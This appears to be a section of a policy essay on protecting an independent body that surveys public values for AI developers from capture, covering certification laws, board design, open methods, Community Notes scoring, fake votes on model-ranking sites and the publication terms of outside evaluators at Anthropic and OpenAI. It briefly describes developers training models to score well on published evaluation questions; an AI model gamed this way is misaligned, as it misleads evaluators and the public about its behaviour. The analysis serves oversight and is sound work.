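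Some American states have begun to certify organizations that evaluate AI. These laws concern safety testing, but they would matter to an elicitation body that also tests models. Besides California's designation law, Kalkar and colleagues describe a Connecticut pilot in which the state may choose up to five organizations. A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organizations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

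Certification can free an evaluator from pressure to please its clients, especially where the law obliges companies to hire one. But it gives some of the clients' power to the certifier. An organization that depends on a federal licence could lose its business if an official disliked its findings, and the president can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce at will. A proposed licence in Ohio would require independence from the AI industry, but that requirement would not protect evaluators from the officials who license them.

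A safer law would let any organization that meets published criteria qualify and let a refused applicant appeal to a court. The criteria should cover methods and conflicts of interest but not opinions. Keeping opinions out is harder for values research than for security testing, because an official can easily present disagreement with a question as a criticism of its method.

Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that labs start by publishing who makes their decisions, which they can do without anyone's permission. Contracts and laws can follow. They point out that banking supervision also began as an agreement among banks before statutes made it binding. An elicitation body could follow the same order by publishing its rules for appointment and dismissal now, then asking developers to accept them by contract. The risk is that the process stops at publication and the rules never become binding.

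### When protection keeps the wrong people in office

Any guarantee that protects honest directors from removal also protects a captor's directors. Suppose a captor gains the power to appoint directors to the five-member board described earlier, where one seat opens at the start of each year. It fills the seats that open in years one, two and three, then loses that power. The seats that open in years four and five belong to the remaining honest directors, so the captor keeps its majority until year six, when the first of its own seats opens.

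Humphrey's case shows that protection from dismissal can obstruct elected reformers as well as captors. As a commissioner, Humphrey had denounced the FTC as a tool for spreading socialist propaganda. Roosevelt had won an election on a programme of economic reform, yet the law required him to keep a regulator who was hostile to it. The majority in *Slaughter* relied on a general form of this argument, that voters cannot hold anyone responsible when power belongs to officials whom nobody they elected can dismiss.

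This argument is weaker for an organization that only measures opinion, because people who dislike its survey can ignore it or run another. The argument gets stronger as developers and governments come to rely on the results.

One safeguard is to divide the power to appoint directors among outsiders. A statistical society, a university, a consumer group, a court and a panel of past participants could each choose one of five directors. If each appointer has an independent 20% risk of capture, the chance that a captor controls at least three of the five seats is about 6%. However, appointers with no stake in the body may pay little attention to their choice. They may also be too similar. Five institutions in one capital could pick five people with the same views, and a captor would then need to persuade only that circle.

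A sunset clause ends an arrangement on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, which limits how long bad directors can stay. But it also gives whoever controls the renewal a great deal of influence as the date approaches, much as Meta's control over new funding gives it influence over the Oversight Board. A body may avoid awkward surveys in the year before its charter expires. It would be safer for the directors' terms to expire while the body, its funding and its published method continue.

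Anthropic's trust takes nearly the opposite approach. Its lawyers say the share of stockholders needed to change it grows over time, because commitment matters more as AI becomes more powerful. This works well if the trust's design is sound. But the lawyers also call the trust a modest experiment, and the rising threshold makes any mistakes in it harder to correct each year.

Regular outside review is less drastic. For example, a reviewer could compare the body's surveys with its published method every three years, and a serious unexplained departure could count as cause for removal. The reviewer should be able to bring charges but not decide them, since otherwise a captor would only need to win over the reviewer. Reviews take staff time, and a hostile government could harass the body with repeated reviews, so the charter should fix how often they happen.

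### Choosing a country

Hanretty and Koop's finding about the rule of law suggests that founders who can choose a country should consider its courts before they refine their organization's charter. But the finding is based on state regulators, which cannot move to another country, so it does not predict what a private body would gain by moving.

Moving an organization's legal home changes less than people may expect, because each part of its work still depends on the government where it takes place.

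| What is in the country | What its government can do |
|---|---|
| Legal registration | Change the law on nonprofits, or dissolve the body |
| Staff | Refuse visas, or prosecute |
| Bank account | Freeze the money |
| Participant data | Order its disclosure |
| Participants | Forbid or frighten them from answering |

If a survey group registers abroad but keeps its office and staff at home, its own government can no longer appoint the board or rewrite the charter. That protection would have helped Levada's team at VTsIOM, but the government can still raid the office. If the staff leave too, the group is much safer but may find it harder to reach the people it wants to survey. Officials can also dismiss the group as a foreign organization, and some participants may agree.

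Registering abroad does not make an organization less dependent on an AI company, which can withdraw its money or models from anywhere. It can make the contract between them harder to enforce, because a small nonprofit may have to sue a lab in a distant court. The contract should therefore name a court that the nonprofit can afford to use and whose orders the lab cannot easily ignore.

The RubyGems dispute suggested keeping a survey organization's name and backup files with a separate holder. That holder could be in another country, with instructions to restart the work there if the organization lost control of its board. However, privacy law may forbid sending participants' contact details abroad without their consent.

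## Open methods, published data and rights to publish

Backup files in a safe country are of little use if nobody can tell from them whether a funder interfered with the survey. Five procedures make interference easier to detect or harder to carry out, whoever owns the elicitation body, though each protects only part of the work.

| Procedure | Step it protects | Pressure it misses |
|---|---|---|
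| Fixing the questions and the aggregation rule in advance | Aggregation | Pressure on the plan before anyone records it |
| Choosing questions by lot or through a citizens' panel | Choice of questions | Mass submissions and slanted briefings |
| Publishing anonymized answers | Aggregation and publication | Subjects nobody asked about and people nobody recruited |
| Logging contacts with funders and officials | Funding and choice of questions | Private phone calls, and staff who guess what a funder wants |
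| Repeating the study with a second team | Recruitment and instructions | A slanted question that both teams ask |

### Recording the plan before the answers arrive

Switching between two aggregation rules can reverse a result, and a real study involves other choices too. Suppose an analyst can choose from two aggregation rules, three ways of weighting the sample and two rules for discarding careless answers, which allows 12 analyses of the same data. If each had an independent 5% chance of favouring the funder's preferred statement by luck, the chance that at least one would do so would be 46%. Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but an analyst under pressure still has a good chance of finding a result that pleases the funder.

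Kalkar and colleagues propose that, before testing AI systems, organizations write down their question, their methods and the evidence they need, and that they justify any later change. Their reports would then separate planned tests from exploratory findings. This suits surveys too, because it lets analysts follow up a surprising result without presenting it as something they set out to measure.

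A public register of plans also exposes shelved studies. If a body registers ten surveys and publishes six, readers can see that four are missing and ask why. The register doesn't reveal questions that a lab persuaded the body to drop before anyone wrote the plan.

### Choosing questions by lot

If the public submitted 200 questions and the body drew ten at random, a company that wrote 20 of them would get one into the survey on average. It could raise that to five or six by submitting another 200 under false names. Limiting each person to one question would stop this only if the body could tell people apart, which is also a problem for open votes.

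A draw can also miss important subjects. If 20 of the 200 questions concern police use of AI, there is about a one in three chance that none is drawn. A panel of, say, 50 randomly chosen citizens could make sure major subjects are included and merge duplicate questions. But the panel would rely on staff for briefings and wording, so a captor would try to influence the staff instead. The body could let the panel choose half the questions and draw the rest by lot, so that neither the panel nor the draw determines the whole questionnaire.

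A reader commenting on the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025 complained that tight control over topics, participants and sessions damages trust. The reader, who was promoting a rival project, wanted a permanent database where anyone could post any opinion and others would do the analysis. Separating the answers from the analysis is a good idea, but a database without moderation or deletion would mostly contain the views of people who chose to post, and they couldn't withdraw answers they later regretted.

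### Open answers, repeat studies and contact logs

Outsiders use open data. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that hundreds of people built on its Global Dialogues dataset in a 2025 competition, producing research papers, benchmarks, games and visualizations. But few people have a reason to do the duller work of checking whether the published averages are right, so the organization that collects the data may have to pay someone to do it.

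An organization could pay a second team to repeat a whole study. If two honest teams each survey 1,000 people, their results on a question will usually differ by less than about 4 percentage points. A larger gap would be a reason to check how each team recruited its participants. Repeating every study would double the cost, but repeating one in five would add only about 20%. If those studies were chosen at random after publication, staff could not know in advance which ones would be repeated. The second team needs a different funder and a different recruitment company, or both studies may have the same fault.

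A contact log would list every request from a funder, company or official, including those staff refused. Such a log might have settled whether a sponsor set Ruby Central's deadline in 2025. It would not have helped in the earlier example, where staff softened a report without hearing from anyone.

### Openness without control

Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter) shows how much openness can achieve when one company keeps control. Users write short corrections to posts, and other users rate whether they are helpful. A simple majority would let the larger political side win, so the scoring favors corrections that people who usually disagree with each other rate as helpful.

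In simplified form, the program predicts each rating as

$$\text{rating} = m + r + h + p \times q$$

Here *m* is the average rating on the whole site, *r* is how generous the rater is, and *h* is how helpful the note is. The rater's position *p* and the note's position *q* measure how far each leans to one side. The program estimates these positions from past ratings by choosing the values that fit best. It attributes a rating to shared leanings as far as it can before attributing it to the note's helpfulness. A note generally appears in public only if *h* is high enough.

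Suppose *m* is 0.4, and raters on the two sides have positions of +1 and −1. The first side rates note A at 0.9 and the second rates it at 0.1, while both sides rate note B at 0.7. If 90 of 100 raters come from the first side, A has the higher average, 0.82 to 0.70. But the formula attributes most of A's support to shared leanings and gives it a helpfulness of 0.1, compared with 0.3 for B. Adding raters from the first side would raise A's average without raising its helpfulness.

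The method measures agreement rather than truth. A correct note that one side dislikes may never appear, especially on the subjects where people most need a correction. An elicitation body that uses such a rule will also tend to leave out whatever divides the public. The Collective Intelligence Project combines this kind of scoring with other methods in its Global Dialogues to record minority concerns as well as majority views.

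X publishes the scoring code for Community Notes, along with files of notes and ratings under pseudonyms. Anybody with enough computing power can rerun the code and check whether a note scored high enough to be shown, but cannot use the files to find ratings that X left out. X still owns the service and can change the threshold, decide who may rate, or close the programme without a vote by raters. Critics could copy the code and start again elsewhere, but they could not attach their notes to posts on X. Meta also adopted community notes, but gave its users no more control than X's users have.

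### Votes from people who aren't neutral

Open methods do little against participants who cheat. On a ranking site such as Arena, a visitor who recognizes one of the two anonymous models can vote for it regardless of the answers. The company that built a model can probably recognize it most easily.

The more honest votes a model has, the more fake ones it takes to change its score. Suppose a model has won half of 3,000 honest votes against equally rated opponents. About 90 fake votes in its favor would raise its score by 10 points, and about 180 would raise it by 20. That could be enough to overtake several models. With 30,000 honest votes, the same gains would take ten times as many fake ones.

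Finding the right comparisons takes more work. If a site chose pairs evenly from 100 models, each model would appear in 2% of comparisons, so a cheat would have to complete about 4,500 comparisons to vote on a given model 90 times. That much activity would stand out on one account, but might go unnoticed if spread across many.

Arena argues that fresh votes soon remove the effect of luck. By the same argument, they would soon remove the effect of a single burst of fake votes, but not the effect of a steady supply.

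A site can require visitors to log in, limit how often they vote, and set aside votes from accounts that nearly always favour one company. But logins drive away honest visitors and make those who stay less anonymous, and a filter may discard the votes of somebody who sincerely prefers one model. Arena encourages outsiders to examine its open datasets, which helps them look for suspicious patterns, but a cheat who can see which votes counted can learn how to avoid the filter. Waiting a few months before releasing individual votes would reduce that risk and still let outsiders check them later.

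An invitation-only survey is much harder to manipulate in this way, because one dishonest person among 1,000 randomly chosen participants can move a result by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

### What evaluators may publish

Methods and data are useful to the public only if the organization that holds them is free to release them. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The terms of that access show what a small organization can currently obtain from a large lab.

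Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would have access similar to an employee's and publish their results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions. Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of "certain sensitive findings" (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

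OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Two of them have published more detailed terms: Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
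|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | No company veto | No redaction just because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce has editorial control |
| What the company may seek to remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the evaluator say that a removal mattered? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notable extra limit | None reported | Findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |

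The right to redact can be broad in practice. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work began in August, two months before the announcement, so it may not have followed exactly the same terms.

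METR was still able to publish its conclusions, including its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A company with a veto might well have blocked the finding about the threshold. Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, and *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a field without settled methods cannot develop safety standards that way.

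METR could at least tell readers what was missing. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right with OpenAI, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right an essential part of the arrangement. But Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Restrictions on conversations may matter as much as redactions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms that let Apollo say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee told Apollo, but Apollo cannot publish the information without other proof. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An employee with a complaint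 about the company would have good reason not to contact Apollo. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### Terms for an elicitation body

An elicitation body can reasonably ask for stronger terms than these evaluators have, because the answers that 1,000 members of the public gave to a survey are not valuable secrets like a lab's training methods. Unless the body also tests unreleased models, a company has little legitimate reason to remove anything.

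Its contracts with funders, labs and governments should contain these terms:

- The body publishes the questions, the sample, the aggregation rule and the results, whatever they are.
- The other party may see a draft for 30 days, after which the body is free to publish.
- The other party may ask to remove only what the contract lists, such as personal data, security flaws or details of unreleased products, and must give a written reason.
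- The report marks each removal and explains whether it affects the conclusions.
- An outsider acceptable to both sides settles disputes by a fixed date.
- Money and access continue until the study ends, regardless of its findings.
- If the other party stops a study early, the body may say so and publish what it has.

The deadline matters because a delay can be as damaging as a veto. Advice given after a company has announced its decision is usually too late, as the Oversight Board found with fact-checking.

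The last term has a recent precedent. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was able to disclose this. If outside organizations had no right to disclose such changes, a company could quietly cancel any part of a study that seemed likely to embarrass it.

A fair process for settling disputes is harder to arrange. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how disputes go from a contact at OpenAI to its executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. This is better than letting the team under assessment decide, but the dispute stays within OpenAI's own structure. Kalkar and colleagues would give the final decision to a neutral authority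 whose rulings bind both sides. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not pass a test by withholding information.

The body should keep its own copy of the data from the first day. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data from its automated system, and failed to give the state's auditors complete and timely records. A survey group whose answers are stored on a lab's servers could have the same problem.

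A small organization may not be able to get a company to accept all these terms. Transluce plans to report which access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, using a standard called AEF-1. The Collective Intelligence Project helped found the forum that publishes the standard. If several bodies adopted the same minimum terms, a company would find it harder to choose the most compliant one.

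### When openness causes harm

Anonymized data can still identify people. Suppose a body surveys 1,000 people and publishes each person's answers with their gender in two categories, age in five, region in ten and education in four. That gives 400 combinations. If people were spread randomly and evenly across them, about 80 participants would have a unique combination. An employer or official who knew that one of these people had taken part could look up that person's answers. Without the regions, there would be 40 combinations with about 25 people in each, and almost nobody would have a unique one.

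Publishing individual answers is most dangerous in countries where criticizing the government is a crime, and the body shouldn't publish answers from those countries if a leak could send someone to prison. It could instead publish totals and let approved researchers check the full data in a controlled setting, without taking copies. Kalkar and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for companies' secrets. Neither the funder nor the government should choose the researchers, since either could then exclude critics or obtain the answers itself.

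Openness can also help a developer game an evaluation, because a lab can train a model to do well on the particular questions the body publishes. The body can record a fingerprint of the questions in advance, keep them private while they are in use, and publish them when it replaces them. Outsiders have to wait until then to confirm that nobody altered the test. An opinion survey needs less secrecy, because knowing the aggregation rule gives a randomly chosen participant hardly any extra influence.

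### When the developer ignores the findings

A developer can read an honest, open and carefully repeated survey and change nothing. Publishing the survey still has some value in that case, because it stops the developer from claiming that the public agrees with it and gives journalists, customers and legislators something to quote. But if developers never respond, participants may reasonably ask why they should take part.

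A duty to respond in public is a modest remedy because it does not require action. Meta must answer each recommendation from its Oversight Board within 60 days. It has adopted many of them, but it has left the Board's request for metrics on its election safeguards unmet for years.

If any reply satisfies the duty to respond, a company can simply thank the body and promise to consider its findings. In a useful reply, the company states whether it accepts, partly accepts or rejects each finding, gives its reasons, and sets a date for any change. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies document their corrections and that evaluators then retest the system and keep unresolved disagreements visible in the assessment record. The company and an oversight body would see the full record, while the public would see only a summary statement. An elicitation body could retest a model's behaviour in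 the same way and publish the outcome. For example, if a developer agreed that its chatbot should treat all governments alike, the body could send the chatbot the same request about each of 20 governments before and after the change.

The duty should start at a fixed point, such as the day of publication, and cover rejected findings as well as accepted ones. A company has good reasons to reject some findings, because the public may want something unsafe or technically impossible, and two surveys may disagree. Requiring adoption would also make the body a far more attractive target for capture, because whoever controlled its questionnaire would then have direct control over models.

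A contract can require a developer to reply to findings, but only if the developer is willing to sign it. A law could bind developers that refuse, but it would have to limit the duty to findings from listed organizations, since no company could answer every poll about AI. That would give power to whoever keeps the list. The safest test for listing an organization is whether it has published its plan, its data and its contacts with funders, because a court can check that without judging the findings.
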